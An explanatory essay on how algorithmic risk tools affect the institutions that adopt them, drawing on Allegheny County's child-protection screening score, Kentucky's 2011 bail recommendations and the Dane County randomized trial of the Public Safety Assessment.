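# How Adding an AI Component Changes the Behavior of the Institution Around It

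## Judging a model and judging the institution that uses it

Courts, child-protection agencies, hospitals and insurers use software to help their staff decide whom to release from jail, which families to investigate, which patients to watch closely and which claims to pay. The software ranges from formulas with fewer than ten inputs to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can read and write documents. In most of these settings a person still makes the final decision. An institution that adds a tool therefore changes one part of an arrangement that also includes staff, rules, files and budgets, and these may change in response.

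Developers tend to test the tool alone, by running it on past cases and checking how well its outputs match what later happened. This is a model-level evaluation. An institution-level evaluation compares decisions, workloads, records and outcomes with and without the tool. A tool can do well in the first kind of evaluation while the second shows that it makes no difference or does harm.

### From a phone call to a court order

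Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) gives the fullest account of how a report moves through the county's system. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county.

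When a teacher reports that a child comes to school hungry, state staff sort the report first. If a report alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. If it alleges neglect, as most reports do, a county call screener decides whether to accept it for investigation ("screen it in") or close it ("screen it out"). The screener can look up everyone in the household in the county's linked records, which cover earlier reports, foster care, courts and jail. Before 2016, screeners had little guidance on how to weigh those records, and the county could not tell whether they had opened them. Screeners also did not find out what happened to the families, so they learned little from experience.

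Now the screener also runs the model, which produces a score from 1 to 20. When the score is above 17 and the report involves a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number, and investigation becomes the default, which only a supervisor can override. For some low-scoring families without young children, the default is not to investigate. For families in between, the screener sees the score but no recommendation.

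If the report goes forward, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to finish. The investigator does not see the score. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which can bring monitoring, services or, usually as a last resort, a court order removing the child. The county's records of all this become inputs to the score the next time someone reports the family.

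The model enters the process at one point, and its effect on the child depends on how the screener uses the score. Even the outcome it predicts is a decision made within the system. Allegheny County's public description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A report by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines it more exactly as the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The judge's later decision therefore stands in for harm. If a child with a low score suffers harm that nobody notices, a test against the county's records counts the low score as correct.

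### Scores, recommendations and two ways to grade them

The hotline's number is a risk score, which a statistical model produces to rank people or cases by their predicted chance of a bad outcome. A recommendation is an action that the tool suggests, usually because someone has applied a policy cut-off to the score, such as "above 17, investigate". In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright (2024) stresses this distinction because the same predictions can lead to many different recommendations. If Allegheny lowered its cut-off from 17 to 12, many more families would face investigation by default, without any change to the model.

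An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation, such as a supervisor closing a report that the tool had marked for investigation. Overrides are common. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in 61 percent of the reports marked for automatic screen-in between December 2016 and November 2018.

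How good is a score? Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, point out that if fewer than 5 percent of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it:

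AUC = P(score of a case with the outcome > score of a case without it)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.70, if someone randomly picks one defendant who missed court and one who appeared, there is a 70% chance that the model gives the higher score to the one who missed court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

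Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of people a 10 percent risk of reoffending, about 10 percent of them reoffend. A model can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated, since halving every probability would ruin its calibration but leave its ranking of people, and therefore its AUC, unchanged. Very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration. An analyst can calculate both measures from old case records, without any contact with judges.

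### Three questions that need separate answers

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research by three questions: whether the model predicts well, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people with the model decide better than people without it.

In their notation, Y is the outcome, for instance whether a released defendant is arrested again. The model's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), which also depends on information no database holds (U), such as an expression of remorse, and on noise (ε), such as her own fatigue. The first question is how close f(X) comes to Y, and the second is whether f(X) or g(X, U, ε) comes closer. The third is how the judge's decisions with the model's output differ from those she makes alone. In both situations she may also care about matters other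 than risk, such as just punishment.

A model with an AUC of 0.70 predicts better than chance, but it may not improve a court's decisions, because the judge may predict well too. The judge's accuracy is hard to measure because a prison sentence may be meant as punishment rather than reflect a prediction, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free (the problem of selective labels). Laboratory studies get around this by giving volunteers the same few facts that the algorithm uses, and the volunteers have sometimes matched it and sometimes done worse. However, the volunteers worked from a short list of relevant facts, while a real judge has police reports, victim statements and the defendant in the room.

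Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018, in work summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that an algorithm making the release decisions in their bail data could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. This is strong evidence that a model can outperform judges, but the estimate assumes that the algorithm makes the decisions, which in practice judges still do.

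The same model, followed equally often, can make a judge more or less accurate depending on which of its answers she adopts. In an invented example, a judge alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, and a model gets 75. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 15. They disagree in the other 25, where the model is right 15 times and the judge 10. The judge then sees the model's answers and switches to them in 10 of the 25 disagreements. If the model was right in all 10, she finishes with 80 correct, better than either alone. If she was originally right in all 10, she finishes with 60, worse than either alone.

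People may also stick to their own judgment when a model disagrees. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score clashed with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by pointing to its heavy reliance on a family's history.

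Fairness guarantees can also depend on how people use a model. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical tool that is guaranteed to keep racial disparity in treatment below a stated limit if certain cut-offs are used. That guarantee depends on judges applying the cut-offs. If judges depart from them more often for one group of defendants, the guarantee may no longer hold for that court.

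### Four routes from a tool to a change in behavior

Selbst and colleagues call the wider problem the "Ripple Effect Trap", the failure to understand that putting a technology into an existing social system changes that system's behavior and values. They cite an example that doesn't involve AI, the sociologist Steve Barley's research on two otherwise identical hospitals that acquired CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians there soon disputed who could manage the machine and interpret its results.

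The obvious route is new information. A hotline screener gets a summary of records that she would not have had time to read.

A tool can also shift blame away from the person making a decision, which changes that person's incentives. If a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant who is then arrested again, the judge can point to the legislature that wrote the rule. Albright calls this "reputational cover". A recommendation can provide this cover even if the model behind it is poor.

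A model can also increase the institution's workload. If a hospital alert sounds all day, nurses spend time answering it that they would otherwise spend on other patients, even if every alarm is correct.

Finally, people change the records. Selbst and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for criminal courts that relied partly on a questionnaire. An arrestee asked how many of their friends have been arrested has a reason to lie if they suspect how the answer will be used.

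Several of these can operate at once, and a study that compares "tool" with "no tool" will usually combine their effects. Kentucky is useful because its judges already received each defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, the state added recommendations for some defendants without changing the risk calculation. Albright could therefore look for an effect of the recommendation with the information held constant.

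### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

Institutions change for reasons unrelated to software. A county that buys a risk model may also hire staff or respond to a scandal in the same year, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the model.

A randomized trial can measure the effect of giving workers access to a tool. In the simplest version, chance determines whether the worker sees the score for each incoming case. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike in other respects, so researchers can attribute to the tool any later difference too large to be luck. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, with a sample of 4,681, among workers allocating child-protection investigations. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another trial, covering 4,752 child referrals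 over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the standard case records. Such trials measure the effect of access to a score, so they also count cases in which workers ignored it. They can miss effects that spread across an office. If a screener learns from scored cases and applies the lesson to unscored ones, the gap between the groups shrinks even though her behavior has changed.

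Often nobody has randomized anything. The usual substitute is a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change over time in a group that a tool or rule affected against the change in a group that it did not:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (unaffected group after − before)

Allegheny's abuse reports are a natural unaffected group because the county had to investigate all of them before and after it adopted the tool. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the share of investigations ending in an open case rose from 40 to 48 percent for neglect reports and from 40 to 43 percent for abuse reports. The estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. Since investigators never see the score, those 5 points would have to come from a change in which reports they investigate.

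The method is valid only if both groups would have moved in parallel without the tool. Researchers check whether they did so in earlier years. Parallel trends in those years support the assumption but don't prove it, since a drug epidemic that increased serious neglect but not abuse could begin in the same month that the software was introduced.

### Short formulas and language models

Most of the court and child-welfare tools that researchers have studied in these ways are simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 US counties use for bail, adds up whole-number weights for nine factors. Kentucky's tool was a checklist of yes-or-no questions worth points. In 2018, Allegheny switched to a LASSO model, a form of regression that drops inputs which add little. Albright describes COMPAS as a black-box machine learning model, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct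 it point to something close to an ordinary linear formula. They could identify only one deployed crime-prediction tool that used advanced machine learning, a random forest (many decision trees combined) at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Different tools are now arriving in the same kinds of office. In a December 2025 survey of US federal judges, over 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, most often for legal research, and 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily (Bloomberg Government, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026). The survey randomly selected 502 judges, but only 112 responded, and those who like the tools may have been more willing to answer (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). In Britain, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* lists transcription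 and generated documents among the uses in children's social care. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, describes a service that reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and flags people who may need urgent help (*Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*). Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026), drawing on a government transparency record, reports that caseworkers who decide whether to bar someone from working with children now get each referral with an AI-written summary on top. They receive about 1,200 cases a month, and there is no published figure for how often the summaries are right.

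Results from bail formulas do not automatically carry over to language models that summarize case files. A summary has no AUC because there is no single outcome to check it against, and "override" has no clear meaning where the tool proposes no action. The tool also enters the process at a different point. A judge who hears "high risk" has other facts about the defendant and can disagree, while a caseworker who reads the summary and skips the file may not know there was anything to disagree with. The older studies give good reason to look for shifted blame or extra work around a language model, but they can't be used to predict how large either will be.

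## Kentucky's bail law: risk scores with a recommendation attached

Bail is the set of conditions on which an arrested person may leave jail before trial. The judge can simply tell the defendant to come back to court, or can set money bail, a sum the defendant must post before release. People who can't pay stay in jail even though no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

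Legally, bail should be the lowest amount that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. A judge setting bail is therefore mostly predicting what the defendant will do, which is why many courts have bought or built formulas to help.

### What the judge heard before and after June 2011

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. A pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews the defendant after the arrest and calls a judge within 24 hours. The judge hears the charges and a description of the incident, then decides in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges.

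By 2011 the officer also had a risk score to report. It came from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points, and ranged from 0 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, by far the most of any item. A past failure to appear in court added 2, and so did a past misdemeanor conviction. The judge heard only whether the score counted as low risk (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

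A hypothetical defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2), a felony conviction (1) and no verified means of support (1) scores 13, which is moderate. If the felony was violent, the score is 14, and the judge receives a rating of "high".

House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011. Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up over the previous decade, and legislators wanted fewer people in them. The law kept the existing risk calculation but required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, previously an optional part of their phone call. It also made release without money bail the recommended decision for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

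The legislators were asking judges to use money bail much less often. About 90 percent of cases scored low or moderate, but before the law judges had gone without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright points out that a recommendation matching judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, rather than all scores below 14.

### A jump that wore off

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by law professor Megan Stevenson, was the first published study of the law's effects. It used records of more than a million criminal cases and an interrupted time series, a method that tracks an outcome over time and looks for a break when a policy begins. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post money rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports from her study, and by more among low- and moderate-risk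 defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It rose by 4. Much of the shortfall came from judges overriding recommendations. Another reason is that some defendants would have paid a few hundred dollars in bail and gone home anyway. Dropping money bail for them changes the court's paperwork and their families' finances but not the jail population.

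Stevenson found that failures to appear and pretrial crime both rose with the extra releases. These results were much worse than the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated, but in their simulation an algorithm chose whom to release by risk. In Kentucky, the legislature pushed for more releases in general, and judges chose which defendants to release. Some increase was also almost automatic, since a person in jail can't miss a court date.

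By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial increase in release without money bail had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, had the same impression and said that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

Habit is a natural explanation, though other things were changing in those years. In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, which somewhat changed what "moderate risk" meant. Between 2013 and 2017 the state also ran Administrative Release, a program that applied automatically to eligible defendants instead of leaving every case to a judge (Albright 2025). If such a program removes the easier cases, judges' remaining decisions will look harsher even if no judge has changed. Still, anyone who stopped evaluating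 the law after six months would have reported an effect more than twice as large as the one that lasted.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, so isolating the effect of the *recommendation* requires a narrower measurement. The law also required judges to consider risk levels that some of them may have been ignoring. The same bill, about 150 pages long, changed who got arrested by directing police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors.

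Albright's March 2024 draft addresses this problem using about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offenses that were supposed to move from arrest to citation. The scoring formula did not change during this period, so its AUC and calibration on any given set of old cases were the same before and after the law. No evaluation of the model alone could have detected the changes that followed.

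The first design is a difference-in-differences comparison. Low- and moderate-risk cases gained a recommendation in June 2011 and high-risk cases did not, so the high-risk cases control for other changes in Kentucky's courts. The share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to that group, from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about half. When estimated separately for each score from 0 to 13, the increases range from roughly 10 to 20 points. The share rose 14.8 points from a base of 60 percent for defendants with a score of 0, and 10.1 points from a base of 18 percent for those with a score of 13, a much larger increase in relative terms.

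One weakness is that Albright could use less than three months of decisions from before the law, because Kentucky had adjusted the checklist's weights on March 18, 2011. The two groups moved in parallel over those weeks, but the short period makes this a weak test.

The second design compares only defendants close to the line. Defendants who score 13 and 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only a score of 13 came with a recommendation. Two other things also change at that line. The judge hears "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction rises from around 40 to 60 percent. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap in the share of defendants avoiding money bail before and after the law, then subtracted the first gap from the second (a "difference-in-discontinuities"). The gap grew from 6.1 points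 to 13.7, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 7.6 points. Only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is again an increase of almost half.

But some judges may never have asked about the risk level until the law made them. If so, part of the 7.6 points would come from those judges hearing "moderate" for the first time. This can be checked at the line between low and moderate risk, a score of 6. The label changes there but the recommendation doesn't, since either both groups have one or neither does.

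| Line between levels | What differs across the line | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate | Risk label | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Moderate and high | Risk label, prior felonies and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.1 points | 13.7 points |

If every judge had been using the labels all along, the gap between low and moderate should have been the same before and after the law. The earlier gap was 6.7 ÷ 8.3, or about 81 percent, of the later one, which suggests that judges were using the labels in about 81 percent of cases before the law. Dividing the earlier gap at the upper line by that share gives 6.1 ÷ 0.81, or about 7.5 points, and leaves 13.7 − 7.5 = 6.2 points for the recommendation. This estimate is probably too low, because the correction scales up the whole 6.1 points, including the part that comes from prior felonies, which judges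 could hear about even if no one mentioned a risk level.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. About 7 percent of cases were misdemeanors in which the defendant had no risk factors. Judges could see without a formula that these defendants were low risk, so they would have learned little, if anything, from the label. Yet the share of these cases decided without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

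The later version of the paper, from April 2025, includes the correction in its main result. Albright still puts the effect of the whole policy change at about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk cases, but estimates that the recommendation itself caused an increase of 30 to 40 percent for cases near the cut-off. The lower figure is the better one to use for the recommendation alone. McKay's 50 percent figure for cases just below the cut-off comes from an earlier version.

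Neither version can speak to the fading, because the data end in June 2013.

### Why a recommendation might matter to someone who already has the score

Albright argues that the legislature's recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants mattered, even if judges already knew the risk level, because it gave judges reputational cover. Only their lenient mistakes become public, when a released defendant misses court or commits a new crime. Because Kentucky's judges are elected, this gives them a reason to be harsher than the risk alone would justify.

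Albright turns this into a small model. Let p be the chance of misconduct if the judge forgoes money bail, and m the cost to the judge's reputation if misconduct follows. Let d be the expected cost, as the judge sees it, of setting money bail, which is the chance that the defendant ends up detained times the cost of detaining them. The model assumes that misconduct after money bail costs the judge nothing, because the public will think the judge was right to be tough. The judge then forgoes money bail when

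p × m < d

A made-up example shows how protection from blame can change a judge's decision. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 0.3 and d is 2. If the judge's penalty for misconduct after a lenient decision is 8, the expected penalty for leniency is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. That is more than 2, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and the judge can cite that recommendation to an angry reporter. If that lowers the penalty from 8 to 6, the expected penalty for leniency is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, despite knowing that the defendant is just as risky as before.

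With the same numbers, the judge's threshold for setting money bail, d ÷ m, rises from 2 ÷ 8 = 25 percent to 2 ÷ 6 = 33 percent. The decision changes only for defendants whose risk falls between the two. Those below 25 percent would have avoided money bail anyway, and those above 33 percent still get it.

In Kentucky, decisions became more lenient for low- and moderate-risk defendants and did not change for high-risk ones. The model predicts this pattern if recommendations work by reducing the consequences judges face for a mistake. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, Kentucky's should have had no effect, because the risk levels were already available.

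This is decent evidence against the first theory but only indirect evidence for the second, since several other explanations predict the same pattern. Some judges may think they ought to do what the legislature asks. Others may find it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for overriding it, even a two-word one. And the recommendation may have contained information after all. A judge can infer from the label "moderate" that a defendant is riskier than one labeled "low", but not how risky. A judge who learns that the legislature considers moderate-risk people safe enough to release without money bail may revise p, not m. The court records show what the judge decided, but not what the judge and the officer said on the phone or what the judge feared.

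Albright's data allow a rough test of this theory. Judges who worry about losing their seats should value cover most, so one might expect those who had faced an opponent in the 2010 election to respond more strongly. Among the 94 judges for whom Albright could find this information, there was no clear difference. I wouldn't count this heavily against the theory, because the group is small and having had an opponent last time is a poor measure of fearing one next time.

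The fading is harder to explain if judges released more people because the recommendation gave them cover. The recommendation was still law in 2016, so a judge who released someone could still have pointed to it. Perhaps the cover weakened as the reform stopped being news, or perhaps much of the early response was ordinary compliance with a new rule. No study of Kentucky has distinguished between these explanations.

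Evidence from elsewhere makes the blame explanation more plausible but doesn't settle it. Albright cites reporting that New York judges, after that state's bail reform, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics objected in part that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts and found that judges under pressure from caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny invoked risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to legitimize punitive decisions. So although Kentucky's legislature offered judges protection from blame only for leniency, a high score can also protect a judge who wants to be harsh.

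### One recommendation, unequal effects

Albright's 2024 draft finds that the racial gap in Kentucky's bail decisions grew, even though every defendant with a score of 10 got the same recommendation, whatever their race or county. The finding runs counter to a common argument for tools like this, that they make courts more consistent.

Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterward, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it. The difference-in-differences estimate is a gain of 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Differences in the scores don't explain this. Black defendants did score higher on average (6.4 against 5.3), but if judges had always followed the recommendations, the gap across all cases would have been 3.3 points instead of 9.3.

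Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges in how much they responded to the recommendation. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less, for defendants of both races. For every 10 additional percentage points of Black defendants in a judge's caseload, the response was about 4 points smaller. When Albright let the estimated response vary by judge, the racial difference in the effect shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

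A racial gap can open up even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 defendants, all with the same score. The first sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and the second sees 500 of each. Both judges initially forgo money bail for 30 percent of defendants of each race, so there is no gap. After the recommendation is introduced, the first judge raises that rate to 50 percent and the second to 35 percent, each applying the same rate to both races. Across the two courts, 625 of 1,400 white defendants now avoid money bail, or about 45 percent, compared with 225 of 600 Black defendants, or 37.5 percent.

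The gap is visible only in the combined decisions of the whole state. Auditing the checklist would not reveal it, because equal scores still lead to equal recommendations, nor would auditing each judge separately.

Stevenson had found something similar for release from jail. Judges with more white defendants became more lenient after the law, and no change in racial disparities remained once she allowed different courts to follow different trends. In both studies, geography drives most of the pattern. The pattern is still harmful, because a Black defendant who has to pay for release isn't helped by the fact that white defendants in the same jail have to pay too.

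Albright suggests that those judges may have responded less because they expected the recommendation to give them less political cover in racially mixed places, where earlier research on the US South also found harsher punishment. The evidence for this is weaker. Counties with many Black defendants differ in other ways, and when Albright added measures of county population and whether a county was rural, the link between a judge's caseload and response became too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Something about larger, more urban courts could be responsible instead. The abstract of the April 2025 version no longer mentions the racial result, so for now the evidence for it comes from the 2024 draft and Stevenson's earlier finding.

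## The Dane County trial: bail decisions changed and outcomes did not

Kentucky's legislature changed the rules for every court at once, so researchers had to work out afterward how much of the change in bail came from the recommendation. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the formula that had replaced Kentucky's checklist in 2013. The last digit of the case number determined whether the official setting bail saw a recommendation. The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each one for two years.

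### Nine facts, two scores and a flag

The foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop the PSA as a tool that any US court could use without interviewing the defendant. The PSA has nine inputs, most of which come from criminal records, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from APPR, a project that supports courts using the tool. The inputs are the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another case was pending at the time of the arrest, past misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the last two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not inputs.

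Court staff add up points for these facts and convert the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. A separate yes-or-no flag marks an elevated risk of a new violent crime.

The recommendation to the judge comes from a second document, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the scores with state law, local policy and the resources available for supervision. Each jurisdiction writes its own framework, but all of them use the same scoring formula.

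By the usual standard, the PSA was well tested. Utah State Courts' *PSA FAQs* describes it as "nationally validated", meaning that researchers had done a model-level evaluation, using case records to check whether people with higher scores got into more trouble. APPR's *PSA Research* argues that consistent validation results should give courts confidence that the PSA, combined with professional judgment, can contribute to better decisions. Dane County's officials were less sure. They had concluded in 2014 that their courts might be missing a validated tool, but Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024) quotes the council's chair, Carlo Esqueda, as saying that without local testing "the results may be unforeseen and unexpected."

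### A printout for even-numbered cases

In Dane County, a court official called a commissioner holds a first hearing for people who are still in jail after an arrest. The commissioner can order a signature bond, under which the person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, or money bail, which Dane County calls cash bail. The commissioner has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes add facts about the person's job, family or record.

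Court clerks calculated the PSA for every case, but the commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived and that nobody else knew the next number, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group.

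Random assignment was especially useful here because the county was changing other things at the same time. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) note in the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, that a local rule had shortened the wait for a first hearing ten months before the PSA arrived. The county was also sending more text-message reminders about court dates, and police were issuing more citations instead of making arrests. These reforms applied to both groups in the trial, so they can't explain a difference between the groups.

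### Different bail, similar outcomes

The final results came in January 2024. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the printout moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. People with higher scores got cash bail more often than similar people in the other group, and people with lower scores got it less often. Their example is the group with a score of 5 for new crime, the second-highest level:

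| Score of 5 for new crime | Signature bond | Cash bail of $500 or less | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner had the PSA | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Commissioner did not have it | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Difference | −13 points | +11 points | +2 points (not significant) |

In the first year's cases, Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less when commissioners had the printout. This effect was stronger than the shift toward the printout's recommendations.

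The changes in bail decisions led to no detectable change in outcomes. Danser and colleagues found that 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent of cases without it involved a new crime before the case ended. Missed court dates, new violent crimes, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. It helps explain the result for jail days that most of the change at score 5 was from no payment to a payment of $500 or less, which some people can afford. Others stay in jail despite a signature bond, for instance because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

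The racial result doesn't contradict the finding from Kentucky. The racial gap there grew mainly because judges in different counties responded differently to the same recommendation, and a trial within one county can't measure differences between counties.

Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes and did no harm, which is slightly stronger than the data support. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) gives counts for each person's first arrest in the full trial: 700 of 2,210 people with the PSA committed a new crime, as did 653 of 2,235 without it. These rates, 31.7 and 29.2 percent, are higher than those in the final summary, and they differ by 2.5 points. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone tends to move such a gap, is about 1.4 points, so the 95 percent confidence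 interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 5.2. The trial is therefore good evidence that the PSA did not reduce crime by much, but weaker evidence that it did not increase crime by a few points.

### A decision with little power over the outcome

How could bail decisions change without changing anything else? Danser and colleagues offer two explanations and describe both as their best guess.

One possible explanation is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score for missing court, and the results for new crimes were similar. But this evidence is subject to the problem of selective labels. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, or supervised them closely, the high scorers who remained in the data would look safer than their scores implied.

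The other explanation is that the type of bond rarely changed what people did. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. The other 95 percent would misbehave in both cases or in neither.

For people with a score of 5, the two figures give a rough idea of how much the changed decisions could have achieved:

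13 points of changed decisions × 5% who respond to bail = 0.65 points less misconduct

A drop of 0.65 points in new crime is less than half the standard error for the full trial. It is about a third of the standard error in the first year's data, which was about 2 points with about 945 people in each group. A trial usually has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is at least about 2.8 standard errors, so detecting this drop would take around 75,000 people in each group, all with a score of 5. The expected effect across the whole trial is even smaller, because the printout made decisions harsher for some people and more lenient for others.

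Multiplying the two numbers assumes that people whose bail changed because of the printout were as likely to respond to bail as anyone else, which may not be true. Misconduct would fall by the full 5 points if this 13-point group included everyone who responds to bail, and would not fall at all if it included none of them. The calculation also applies a figure for all arrested people to those with a score of 5, who have more misconduct to prevent.

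The 5 percent is uncertain because each person gets only one bail decision, and nobody sees what a different decision would have led to. Imai and colleagues show how to estimate such shares from this trial by comparing people who have similar records but received different bail decisions. The comparison is fair only if the records contain everything relevant that the commissioner knew, but they omit what a defense attorney said about someone's job or family. The method also assumes that cash bail never causes misconduct, though Imai and colleagues acknowledge that it might if raising the money pushes someone into financial trouble.

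Buying a better model might help a county if the trouble was poor sorting, but even a perfect model would achieve little if bail rarely changes behavior. Suppose 40 of 100 people would commit a new crime after a signature bond, and a model identifies exactly those 40. If cash bail would deter 5 of them, requiring it of all 40 would prevent 5 crimes, and the other 35 would still happen. The model's AUC would be 1, and no validation study would reveal the problem, because those studies test the predictions and not the effect of the bail decisions that follow.

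### The commissioner, the tool, or both

Outcomes might stay the same even if decisions became more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) tests accuracy directly, using 1,891 first arrests from the trial's early data. It counts a decision as wrong if the commissioner requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. The method uses the trial's random assignment to compare error rates even though nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

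Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when they had. This 5.6-point increase was statistically significant, but the change in the overall error rate was not. Commissioners still overrode about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, and there was no evidence that they were good at identifying the wrong ones.

Following every recommendation would probably have been worse. When the commissioner and the recommendation disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. In 195 of the 284 disagreements in the group without the printout, the commissioner chose a signature bond where the framework called for cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail for substantially more people, with no significant difference in how many were wrongly released.

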